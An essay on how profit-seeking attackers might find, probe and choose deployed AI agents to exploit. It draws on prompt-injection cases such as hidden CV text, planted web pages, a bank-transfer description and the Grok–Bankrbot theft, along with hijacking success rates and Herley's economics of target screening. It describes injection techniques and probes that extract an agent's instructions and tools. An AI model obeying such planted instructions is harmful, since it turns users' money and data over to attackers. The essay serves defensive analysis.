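# How attackers screen AI agents and choose which to exploit

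## AI agents as targets, and the choice an attacker faces

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. While a chatbot replies to a request with text, an agent may open web pages, send mail, run code or pay a bill. People and companies connect agents to their inboxes, files and bank accounts to get this work done, which gives criminals a reason to attack the agents. Agents differ widely in how easily an attacker can manipulate them and how much the attacker could steal through them. Anyone who attacks agents for profit therefore has to decide where to focus their effort, and may benefit from learning about an agent first.

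### Agents and deployments

Definitions of an agent vary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agent as usually having a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and some way of planning. Its designer also sets its goals, permissions and triggers, which are the events that start it working, such as a new email. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition to choose the 30 prominent products it documents. A product had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about crime, because an attacker can use a bank's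 assistant against the customer even if it can only look up transactions and so fails the stricter test.

An attacker faces a deployment, which is one agent as somebody runs it, with its model, instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and exposure to the internet. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues documented run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but they differ a good deal in everything built around the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's approval before a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, carries on without asking once the user has started it. Developers described a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach, for nine of the 30 products, and defences against planted instructions for seven. The researchers found no guardrails for another nine. They relied on what developers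 had published by the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so some may have had undocumented protections.

Many AI agent products for businesses are kits that customers use to build their own agents, and the makers mostly leave the guardrails to the customer. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, requires human approval of actions by default, but a customer can set up agents that start automatically and work in the background without that approval. Two firms using the same kit and the same model can therefore face very different risks.

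Permissions probably account for much of the difference. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that, for convenience, gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. If the company had only let the agent draft orders for a person to sign, the same break-in would have been worth much less to the attacker.

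Login requirements also matter because they determine who can write to the agent directly. Anyone can write to an assistant on a public website, but if the assistant is behind a company login, a stranger cannot write to it directly and might still reach it through an email or web page that it reads.

An agent's vulnerability can also depend on which model it runs and on the checks outside that model. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Haiku, each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through the same ten tasks, six of which contained a planted instruction. Opus declined a fake token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership. Haiku reported that it tried to go along with both, but a filter in the surrounding software blocked the attempts. Both models proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service, and an allowlist (a fixed list of permitted recipients) blocked it. One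 run per task is far too few to rank the models, and the researchers had told both models that they were on a test network.

*APort Vault* (2026) was designed to measure these two lines of defence separately. Members of the public, competing for $6,500 in prizes, made 4,371 attempts to talk a live banking agent into sending money. The study then replayed the attacks on 14 models under five levels of policy, and counted an attack as successful only if money moved to a recipient the policy did not permit. The paper notes that nearly all published measurements test whether the model refuses. A thief cares whether the money moves, so most of the available figures on weak models are only a partial guide to weak deployments.

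### Prompt injection, and break-ins of the ordinary kind

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example of the indirect form. A recruiter has a model score job applications, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, and may well approve the candidate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),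 uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks of this sort that make an agent carry out harmful actions.

David C's title compares injection with an older flaw, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can fix that flaw completely because a database has separate channels for commands and data, and they can force whatever a visitor types into the data channel. A language model has no such channels. It predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filters make injection less likely to work, but David C thinks it may never be fully fixed. He advises designers to assume that it will sometimes succeed, and to treat the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

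An attacker can also break into the computers around a model without manipulating the model itself. In August 2026 Microsoft described three such intrusions, into systems running LiteLLM, which passes requests from a company's applications to model providers; RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for models; and Kestra, which automates workflows. In each case the attackers exploited software that its owner had exposed to the internet, and with Kestra they probably used a flaw that let them skip the login. Attacks on servers left online without a password belong in the same category.

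Attackers look for different things in the two kinds of attack. A software flaw affects only some versions of a program, so an attacker may need only the version number. The same injection, however, can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent running a Claude model from October 2024. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal, averaged 57% when the testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried it 25 times. The model is long out of date, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that an agent is safe.

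Some cases fall between the two. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an attack in which a malicious website compromised a coding agent's working environment even though the model never followed the site's instructions. The model detected the compromise, but the software that approves its commands had let the malware start and then blocked the command to stop it.

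### What there is to gain, and who bears the loss

Money is the obvious reason to attack an AI agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which an attacker got the chatbot Grok to relay a disguised instruction to Bankrbot, a program with access to a crypto wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes web pages with hidden text telling visiting agents to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal, though the text alone doesn't show that any agent complied.

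Attackers may also want data and credentials. CAISI's test tasks included sending a user's largest files to a stranger and forwarding a login code. The intruders Microsoft observed sought the keys companies use for paid access to models and the passwords to the databases behind them. In two of the three intrusions, they also used computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In the LiteLLM case, the intruders installed their own login key so that they could return.

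Some of the gains are less familiar. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, showed in a controlled test that text in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer could make the bank's assistant show the customer a fraudulent request to log in again. The request would appear in the bank's app as a message from the bank. The bank has since fixed the problem. Other attackers want a favourable decision from the AI. Unit 42 found a page built to make an AI reviewer approve a scam advertisement, though the company knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked.

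What an attacker gains varies widely from one attack to another, and an average success rate hides that. CAISI illustrates this with two of its own tasks. Getting an agent to leak a user's files does serious damage, even if it succeeds less often than getting the agent to send a stranger a harmless email, which does almost none.

Who pays depends on what the attacker took. The operator of a deployment gets the bill for stolen computing power and stolen model keys. American law is unsettled on who bears the loss from an agent's payments. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that when a cardholder disputes a charge, the card issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first and may then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can show proper authorisation. That is hard to show when software placed the order. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*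 (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, also expects merchants to bear the loss when a shopper backs out of an agent's purchase. Wire transfers and commercial payments follow a different rule. The customer generally bears the loss, even if nobody authorised the payment, as long as the bank followed in good faith a commercially reasonable security procedure that it had agreed with the customer.

Consumers may have less protection than they expect. CBA, which represents American retail banks and so has an interest in the matter, argues that the legal limit on a consumer's liability may not apply to someone who has given payment credentials to an agent. Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, finds no established way to divide the loss between the customer, the agent's provider and the bank if an attacker hijacks an agent into making a large transfer. The person who pays for a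 loss is often not the one who could have prevented it. For example, a merchant who loses money on a reversed payment couldn't choose which model the shopper's agent was running.

### The four stages of an attack, and what they cost

An attack for profit has four stages: finding targets, probing them, attacking and cashing out.

Finding each target takes very little effort. An attacker can scan the internet for exposed servers, or collect the addresses of companies with an assistant on their website. An attacker using indirect injection may not need a list of targets, because they can publish a page and wait for agents to visit it.

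A probe is a simple test that tells the attacker something about a target before the full attack. It might ask for the same details that Alibaba Cloud sought from AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had its command-line tool return error messages telling agents to send back their name and model, their instructions and the tools they were allowed to use. Alibaba called this a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop, and there is no sign that any agent complied. Probing each target requires at least a request and some way to interpret the reply, and it can give the attacker away. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks on a system, so failed tool calls may warn its owner early. In the RAGFlow intrusion, Microsoft saw what looked like a test request several days before the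 attackers ran any code.

The effort and expense of the attack itself vary most. In a broadcast attack, the attacker sends the same thing to everyone, so each extra target adds almost no work or expense. A planted web page is the clearest example, because one page can reach every agent that reads it. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each target. The Bunq transfer lies in between, because the attacker has to send each customer two cents and find out where to send it. Tailoring an attack can greatly raise its success rate. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the same 2024 Claude model, the success rate rose from 11%, for the best existing attack, to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated workplaces they weren't designed for. An attacker may therefore be able to do some of this work once per model and reuse it on many deployments.

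Cashing out means turning access into money or something else the attacker wants, and much of that work must be done separately for each victim. Someone must sort stolen files and find a buyer or demand a ransom from the owner, and stolen funds need an account to receive them. Cryptocurrency mining is the main exception, because it runs unattended once installed. Even so, the intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case checked the machine for other people's miners and removed their traces, so they evidently expected competition.

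An attacker might have a thousand deployed AI agents within reach. Some run older models, some have no approval step, and a few can move large sums, but they look much the same from outside. The attacker could send them all the same attack, or probe them first and concentrate on those that look vulnerable, which is called screening. The attacker could also go straight for the agents with access to the most money, however well defended they are. The most valuable agents may also be among the weakest if firms hand out payment powers carelessly, but there may be little overlap if firms with more at stake buy better models and insist on approvals. Where money for defence should go depends on which approach attackers take.

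## Why attackers screen: the cost of false positives

An attacker who can't tell weak AI agents from strong ones faces the same problem as an email fraudster. Most people a fraudster emails will never pay, and every exchange after the first email takes time. Cormac Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) works out how a profit-seeking attacker should choose targets under these conditions.

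Security staff use "false positive" for a false alarm, such as a filter blocking a legitimate email. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that attackers have false positives too, which are targets they spend resources attacking but gain nothing from. Attackers also make the opposite mistake and pass over people who would have paid. Reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, and Herley uses a model to find the most profitable balance.

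### The model

The model has a population of N users, M of whom are viable targets. The victim density, d, is M/N. An attack on a viable target always brings a net gain of G, and an attack on anyone else loses C, the cost of trying.

C is rarely zero, because cashing out usually takes work for each victim. A thief who gets a banking password but can't permanently move the money out has made a loss, so that account holder was not a viable target, however wealthy.

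The attacker cannot see who is viable, but some people are visibly better prospects than others. The model reduces everything the attacker can observe about a person, such as their address, employer and accounts, to a single score, x. A higher score means that the person is more likely to be viable. Attacking someone with score x pays on average if

P(viable | x)·G > P(non-viable | x)·C.

The two probabilities add up to one, so this is the same as requiring the chance of viability to exceed C/(G + C). If a success earns nine times what a failure costs, the attacker should try anyone whose chance of being viable is above one in ten.

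Two rates describe a whole campaign. The true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable targets that the attacker attacks, and the false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable ones. The attacker hits d·tp·N viable targets and (1 − d)·fp·N others, so the expected return is

(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N.

If an attacker ignores the scores and attacks everyone, both rates equal one, and the attacks make money only if d exceeds C/(G + C). If one user in a hundred is viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. If failures cost nothing, the campaign is profitable as long as there are any viable targets. Spammers are roughly in this position, so they gain nothing by sorting people first.

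### The ROC curve and where to stop

The value of the scores depends on how well they separate viable targets from the rest. The usual way to describe this is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Suppose the attacker ranks everyone from the highest score to the lowest and works down the list. The true positive rate (tp) and false positive rate (fp) both start at zero and rise to one by the end of the list. The ROC curve plots tp on the vertical axis against fp on the horizontal axis for every possible stopping point.

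If the scores are worthless, viable targets turn up at the same rate all along the line and the curve is a straight diagonal. If they are useful, viable targets cluster near the front, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen viable target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable one. It is 0.5 for worthless scores and 1 for perfect ones. In Herley's main example it is 0.9. The scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the average viable target scores 1.81 standard deviations higher than the average non-viable one. (The paper prints 1.18, evidently a slip.)

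Suppose the attacker goes slightly further down the line, which adds a small amount Δtp to the true positive rate and Δfp to the false positive rate. The extra viable targets bring in d·Δtp·G·N, and the extra non-viable ones cost (1 − d)·Δfp·C·N. Going on pays as long as the first amount is larger. Because the curve keeps flattening, each step brings in fewer viable targets for the same number of failures, and eventually the two amounts are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives the slope of the curve at the best stopping point:

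Δtp/Δfp = ((1 − d)/d)·(C/G).

The curve is steep only near the front of the line, so the attacker should stop early when the number on the right is large. That number is large when viable targets are rare, or when a failure costs a lot compared with what a success brings in. The attacker then deliberately leaves many viable targets alone, because reaching them would mean attacking too many people who yield nothing.

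### When viable targets become scarce

Herley works through a case in which G is nine times C. If one user in ten is viable, the formula gives a slope of 1. On the example curve, the attacker should hit 81.8% of the viable targets and 18.2% of the others. If only one user in a hundred is viable and nothing else changes, the slope rises to 11, and the attacker should hit 34% of the viable targets and 1.3% of the others. The table converts these rates into dollars for a population of 10,000, using illustrative values of $90 for G and $10 for C.

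| | One user in 10 is viable | One user in 100 is viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Viable targets attacked | 818 | 34 |
| Non-viable targets attacked | 1,638 | 129 |
| Profit with screening | $57,240 | $1,770 |
| Profit from attacking everyone | $0 | −$90,000 |

Viable targets are ten times rarer in the second population, but successful attacks fall about 24-fold. The attacker's greater caution accounts for the remaining factor of 2.4. Profit falls about 32-fold, but screening is still the only way to make money in either population.

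The model includes no cost for obtaining the scores. If the attacker had to probe every user to get them, a cost of $5.72 per user would erase the profit in the first population, and a cost of only 18 cents per user would erase it in the second.

At very low densities, an attacker's success depends heavily on the quality of the scores. Suppose 2,000 of 200 million users are viable and G is 100 times C. The best slope is then about 1,000. Herley's rates for that slope imply that an attacker whose scores rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time should attack only 0.19% of the viable targets, or about 4 people. The share rises to 3.52%, or about 70 people, if the scores rank the pair correctly 95% of the time, and to 32.1%, or about 640 people, at 99%. (One passage in the paper gives 80 people for the 90% case, which doesn't fit these rates.) In the 90% case, a further tenfold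 fall in density would cut successful attacks about a thousandfold. Herley therefore suggests that defenders plant decoys, and argues that populations are safer when the same attack doesn't work on everyone.

### Small budgets and few past victims

The formula for the best slope assumes that the attacker has enough money to keep going until results approach the average. Suppose G is 1,000 times C and one user in 10,000 is viable. The best slope is then 10, and Herley treats the attacker as succeeding about once in a thousand attempts. At $20 per attempt, an attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success.

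That calculation is too pessimistic because the one-in-a-thousand success rate applies only to the least promising targets still worth attacking. People ranked above them are better prospects. With the 90% scores, attacks succeed about once in 410 attempts on average, which lowers the chance of 500 straight failures to about 30%. Many small-time criminals would still find that too risky.

An attacker with little money should therefore stop earlier than the formula implies. Herley replaces C/G in the slope with 1/k, where k is the largest average number of attempts the attacker will accept between successes. If the attacker in this example needs a success every 20 attempts, the slope rises from 10 to 500. With the 90% scores, the share of viable targets attacked drops from about 36% to 0.6%.

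Attackers also have to guess the density, the gain and the quality of their own scores. Herley imagines an attacker who overestimates the density tenfold and the gain fivefold, and thinks the scores are 99% accurate when they are 90% accurate. This attacker expects nearly 7,000 times what the best strategy would bring in. A long run of failures may not correct the mistake, since bad luck could also explain it.

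Better scores would help, but Herley doubts that attackers can get them when viable targets are rare. An attacker learns to recognize viable targets from examples, and Herley suggests that reaching 99% scores might take hundreds of them. In the population of 200 million, an attacker who starts with 90% scores can profitably find only a handful. Herley calls this a Catch-22, because the attacker needs good scores to find victims and many past victims to produce good scores. Where victims are plentiful, the attacker can learn quickly but has less need for better scores.

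The Catch-22 is less severe if attackers can learn from each other. Herley assumes that they mostly can't, because criminals who share what they know invite competition. But *Fraudsters target the elderly* (Robinson and Edwards, 2024) cites an earlier report that scammers sell one another lists of past victims, who are good prospects for further scams, such as a fake offer to recover the lost money. Attackers trying a new kind of attack don't yet have such a list.

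### Why the email mentions Nigeria

In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger writes that a fortune is stuck in an African country and offers a share for help moving it abroad. Anyone who agrees soon has to pay fees, and the fortune never arrives. By 2011 the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who had typed only "Nigeria". Yet 51% of the scam emails on a website that collected them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. The writers invented everything else in the story, so they could easily have named another country.

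Herley argues that the email itself screens out people who are unlikely to pay. Sending it costs almost nothing, but following up with each person who replies takes hours of writing and sometimes phone calls. In his model, the attack begins when the scammer answers a reply, and anyone who replies and later backs out is a false positive. An absurd story discourages sceptics from replying, so the scammer spends no time on them. A more believable email would get more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley expects it to earn less overall.

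For example, suppose a scammer emails a million people, ten of whom would each yield $2,000 if pursued, and loses $20 on every exchange that yields nothing. A believable email gets replies from all ten and 1% of everyone else, so the scammer earns $20,000 but wastes about $200,000. An absurd email gets replies from five of the ten and one in 10,000 of everyone else, so the scammer earns $10,000 and wastes about $2,000.

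The lure also avoids part of the Catch-22, because the scammer doesn't need to know anything about the recipients in advance. But it has to filter out the right people. *We will make you like our research*, a study of susceptibility to persuasion, describes three stages of falling for a scam: finding it plausible, responding and losing money. A scammer loses the most on people who find the scam plausible and respond but never pay. An email that these people found implausible would be very valuable to the scammer, but one that reduced replies from everybody would achieve little.

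Herley counted which countries the emails mention but had no data on which emails make money. Radu Umbres considers this the paper's weakest point and offers another explanation in Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* Inexperienced scammers may send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely succeed, while a few better-resourced ones earn more with other stories. Umbres also sees practical reasons to set the story in Nigeria. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a scammer in Nigeria can stage a meeting there with a fake minister much more easily than in Romania. The first successful scammers were presumably Nigerian, and friends and relatives may have copied them, which would also explain why the emails mention neighbouring countries so often.

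Copying and screening are compatible. If people copy the emails that seem to earn money, wording that filters well could spread without anyone knowing why it works. Umbres's suggestion about novices is harder to reconcile with Herley's, because it implies that the Nigerian email persists even though it earns little.

Davi Ottenheimer, in a blog post also titled *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, disputes that the victims are unusually gullible. He and his mother, an anthropologist, studied these emails for seven years and found that the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. He thinks they were confident that they could handle risk and had an unrealistic picture of Africa, which the scammers exploited by mentioning Nigeria. This is a serious objection to Herley's portrait of the victim, although the post gives no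 counts. It weakens his model less, because the model only requires that people who reply to the absurd email be more likely to pay than those who would reply to a believable one, and this could be true of overconfident bankers as well as naive newcomers to the internet.

### Later studies of scammers and their targets

Umbres proposed checking where the scammers really are. If many people outside Nigeria were pretending to be Nigerian, that would suggest they found the label useful. Park, Jones and colleagues collected relevant data on a different fraud in *Scambaiter* (2014). They posted 1,376 advertisements on the classifieds site Craigslist, pricing goods slightly higher than they cost new so that real buyers would stay away. Scammers answered anyway, pretending to pay and asking the seller to ship the goods.

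About half of the 965 internet addresses that the researchers recorded were in Nigeria, as were 70% of the shipping addresses, yet 91% of the phone numbers that the scammers gave were American. Many of these scammers were evidently in Nigeria and had little trouble hiding it. This is some evidence against the idea that scammers mention Nigeria because they have to. Hiding their location also fits Herley's model. People selling phones expect strangers to offer them money, so victim density is probably higher among them than among random recipients of email, and a scammer has less reason to put people off.

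The study also shows that scammers take little care when an attempt requires almost no effort. The advertisements drew 13,215 first messages from scammers, although the prices should have raised suspicion at a glance. Some accounts sent up to 15 identical emails a few seconds apart, which suggests automation. The researchers' software answered 8,048 of the messages and received a second message in 1,626 cases, about one in five. Scammers may have dropped the other exchanges because they looked unpromising, but they may also have lost access to their accounts or had too many replies to handle. Both first and second messages peaked during Nigerian working hours, so people were probably running the tools or supervising them.

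In *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015), Jakobsson and Yen showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to pick the main risk in each. The participants did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On four targeted emails, such as replies to a Craigslist advertisement, between 42% and 63% gave answers the researchers classed as naive. So the traditional story puts most people off, as Herley's explanation requires. But the participants knew they were looking for risks, and the study couldn't show who would have gone on to pay.

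Jakobsson and Yen believe that scammers are replacing the absurd emails with believable ones. They also sent old scam emails to test accounts. One Gmail account that automatically replied "Thanks!" received 90% of them in its inbox, while two others, where the automatic reply had failed, received only 2%. Emails that persuade people to answer may therefore get past spam filters more often, an advantage of believable emails that Herley's model leaves out.

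Robinson and Edwards tested the scammers instead. For a month, their software wrote to known fraudsters and randomly assigned each to one of four invented characters or to a control program with no particular personality. It held conversations with 296 of them. The fraudsters were about equally likely to start a conversation with any of the five, but they sent an average of 5.5 replies to a trusting elderly widow, compared with 4.0 to the control and 3.6 to a rude middle-aged man.

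Fraudsters thus seem to spend more time on people who look like easier victims, and to make that choice after the conversation has started. But the evidence is fairly weak. Of the four characters, only the widow differed significantly from the control (p = 0.027), but a standard correction for four comparisons would require p below 0.0125. A business manager with a corporate email signature also got 5.5 replies on average, so the prospect of a larger payment may matter as much as apparent gullibility.

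None of these studies varied how believable a scam email was and recorded how much money each version made. That experiment would settle the argument about Nigeria, but it would involve defrauding people.

### What happens when conversation becomes cheap

Herley's explanation depends on the labour of answering replies, and language models can now do much of that work. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023) that the slow work of persuading people who replied had limited scams, but that a single scammer with a laptop could now run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once. Such scammers can talk to sceptics too, so they have less need for an absurd story.

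In the model, when one user in a hundred was viable and G was nine times C, the attacker hit 34% of the viable targets. If C falls to a tenth and G stays the same, the best slope drops from 11 to 1.1 and the attacker should hit about 80% of them. The tenfold fall in cost almost exactly offsets the tenfold fall in density.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a trial with 101 participants in which 54% clicked the link in personalised emails that an AI system had researched and written without human help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked the link in the control emails. Many people who click will never hand over any money, so cheaper tailoring through automation may bring an attacker more false positives as well as more victims. The extra false positives matter less if each one also costs less.

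Some costs remain even when the scammer automates the whole conversation. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who may be talking to a real victim or to a defender's chatbot posing as one. After each message, the scammer updates their estimate of which it is, then decides whether to continue the scam, test the other party further or leave. To collect any money, the scammer must eventually reveal a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. If the other party is a chatbot, the defender can report the account, and the scammer has to pay for a new one. Testing for longer reduces that risk, but it delays the scam and may lose a real victim.

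## Whether the weakest target is the one attacked

One well-known economic model of security predicts that criminals will attack the weakest target. If that is right, a company is fairly safe once its AI agent is better protected than most. Another model predicts that many weak targets will escape because finding them costs more than they are worth. In that case, even a badly protected agent may be safe as long as few others share its weakness.

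### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian considers people who share one system and whose separate efforts determine whether it holds up. He describes three ways in which those efforts can combine, using the defence of a city as an illustration:

- **Weakest link:** only the lowest effort counts. The city has one wall of uneven height, and the enemy comes over at the lowest point.
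- **Best shot:** only the highest effort counts. The city has several walls, and the highest one decides the matter.
- **Total effort**, or sum of efforts: all contributions add up. The wall's strength depends on the combined work of everyone who built it.

If two people make efforts x₁ and x₂, the system's reliability depends on min(x₁, x₂) in a weakest-link setting, max(x₁, x₂) in a best-shot setting and x₁ + x₂ in a total-effort setting. When effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who does very little.

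AI agents can fit these patterns. If a company's agents share a mailbox and passwords, an attacker who takes over one of them can reach what the others can, so the whole group is only as secure as its weakest agent. A payment that has to pass several independent checks is closer to a best-shot case, since one good check is enough to stop a theft.

In all three settings, everyone shares the same outcome. This isn't true of a thousand unrelated companies with one agent each, because a thief who robs one doesn't harm the others.

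### The weakest-target game

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, added a model for separate targets, which they called the weakest-target game. Each player chooses a level of protection, e, between 0 and 1. The attacker always compromises the player with the lowest level, or all of them if several tie, and leaves everyone else unharmed. If an attack comes with probability p and does damage L, then player i's expected loss, ignoring insurance, is

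p·L if eᵢ is the lowest level, and 0 otherwise.

In this version of the game, only a player's rank matters. If three companies have protection levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the first is the victim. If they improve to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the first is still the victim and loses just as much. In a second version, the attack on the weakest player succeeds with probability 1 − eᵢ, where eᵢ is that player's protection level, so better protection helps a player even if it remains the weakest.

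Grossklags and colleagues had in mind attackers who want any machines they can get with the least effort, for example to send spam, and unskilled attackers who depend on automated tools. They also mention disgruntled employees, who may already know where their employer is vulnerable. An outsider would have to find out, but the model includes no cost for doing so. The probability of attack, p, is also fixed, so it doesn't depend on whether the attack would make money.

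### Why weak targets often escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. If attackers reliably found and exploited such weaknesses, there should have been many more victims.

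Their explanation is that a criminal who attacks a crowd has to make money on the crowd as a whole. The expected profit from trying one kind of attack on N people is

(1 − s)·(p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N·G_N) − C(N).

Here pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on person i, which falls as that person takes more care. Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain, and s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud anyway. C(N) is the cost of the whole campaign, whereas C in Herley's model of false positives was the loss on one failed attempt.

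Everybody's care affects the sum, so the attacker faces something close to a total-effort defence. It is not exactly that, because extra care by people who are already immune changes nothing. If enough people are careful, the sum falls below C(N) and nobody launches the attack, so the careless escape too. In one of the paper's examples, all users but one switch to strong passwords, and the last keeps "abcdefg". Password guessing is no longer profitable, so that person becomes much safer without doing anything.

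An attacker targeting one particular person would instead look for whatever that person had neglected. But about two billion people were online at the time, too many for most of them to have had a dedicated attacker.

The paper's main example is a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the owner's dog as its password. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of customers, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, all three are true of one customer in a million. The attack is also simple enough for other criminals to think of. If 100 of them try it, they all get into the same accounts, and each gets a hundredth of the money on average. An attacker who works through a million customers can therefore expect to make about one dollar.

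The percentages are invented, and the three traits may well be correlated, since people who post about their dogs may also be more likely to use the dogs' names as passwords. But even if the return were a hundred times higher, it would be only $100 per million customers. Nearly all the work is in the search, because a program would have to look up a million people's pets to find both the dog's name and the username for about 100 of them. The attacker could then try those 100 accounts quickly.

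Competition also makes the weakest targets less attractive than they appear. If m attackers each have a chance p of breaking into an account, m·p of them will succeed on average, so an account that is twice as easy to break into will have twice as many intruders. Locking the others out doesn't raise an attacker's average return, because each attacker is just as likely to arrive late as first. Competition reduces each attacker's income, but it does little to help the victim, who may have several intruders at once.

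The low rate of hijacking fits this theory but doesn't prove it. Florêncio and Herley also think banks catch a large share of fraud, which would protect careless customers even if attackers found them easily. They don't measure how much each factor contributes.

### When weakness is cheap to see

One of Florêncio and Herley's own examples fits the weakest-target game better. Researchers had shown how to make a shop's card terminal accept a European bank card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use the trick, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't have that protection. A thief can usually tell an American card from a European one at a glance and so can easily pick the weaker target, but finding out whose password is a dog's name takes a lot of work. The two models give opposite answers mainly because they make different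 assumptions about whether an attacker can easily see which targets are weak.

Suppose 10,000 companies each run an AI agent, and 20 of those agents can pay strangers without approval. Attacking one of those 20 brings in $500 after all costs except the probe, and attacking any other agent loses $5. A probe shows with certainty which kind of agent a company has. The two columns of this table differ only in the price of the probe.

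| | Probe costs 10 cents | Probe costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of probing all 10,000 agents | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain from attacking the 20 weak ones | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit from probing, then attacking | $9,000 | −$10,000 |
| Profit from attacking everyone unprobed | −$39,900 | −$39,900 |
| What the attacker does | Attacks the 20 weak agents | Leaves all of them alone |

The attacker has to probe 500 agents, on average, to find a weak one. That costs $50 at the lower price and $1,000 at the higher one, and one success gains $500. In general, if each probe costs c and a share d of the agents are weak, searching is profitable only if c/d is less than the gain from one success.

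At $2 a probe, the 20 weak companies are safe only because there are so few. If 50 companies had the same weakness, the attacker would earn $5,000 from the search and hit all 50. At 10 cents a probe, even three weak companies would be worth finding.

An attacker who broadcasts an attack, such as a planted web page, doesn't need to search for weak agents. Only weak agents obey it, so the victims are much the same as if the attacker had targeted only those agents.

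Attackers have to recover the cost of developing even a broadcast attack. Allodi and Massacci argue that this fixed cost leads mass attackers to ignore most software flaws. Their model predicts that such attackers will generally exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer easy ones and be slow to adopt new ones, and a large dataset of recorded attacks supported these predictions. Language models may be lowering the cost. The blog post *Failure got cheap* describes a simple model by Carlini and colleagues (2025), in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. If AI makes that work much cheaper, flaws in programs with few users become worth exploiting, and an unusual weakness would offer less protection than it used to.

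### How informative a probe has to be

The example assumed a probe that is never wrong. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) shows how reliable an imperfect sign of viability must be. If a share d of targets is viable and the attacker needs at least a share T of attacks to succeed, the sign must be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the sign must be about 500 times as common among viable targets.

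This is a demanding standard. In the medical data Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, despite decades of research and millions of examples. A sign that works well in one population can also be nearly useless in another. If it gives a 90% chance of viability when one target in 100 is viable, it gives a chance of just under 1% when one in 100,000 is. (The paper puts this at 0.09%, using an approximation that breaks down at probabilities as high as 90%.)

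Guesses about who is gullible or rich are unlikely to come close to 500. Technical signs can identify weak targets much better. A program's version number can separate vulnerable servers from the rest almost perfectly, although it doesn't show whether they hold anything worth stealing. A single test for prompt injection is less informative than a version number.

### Attackers who go after value

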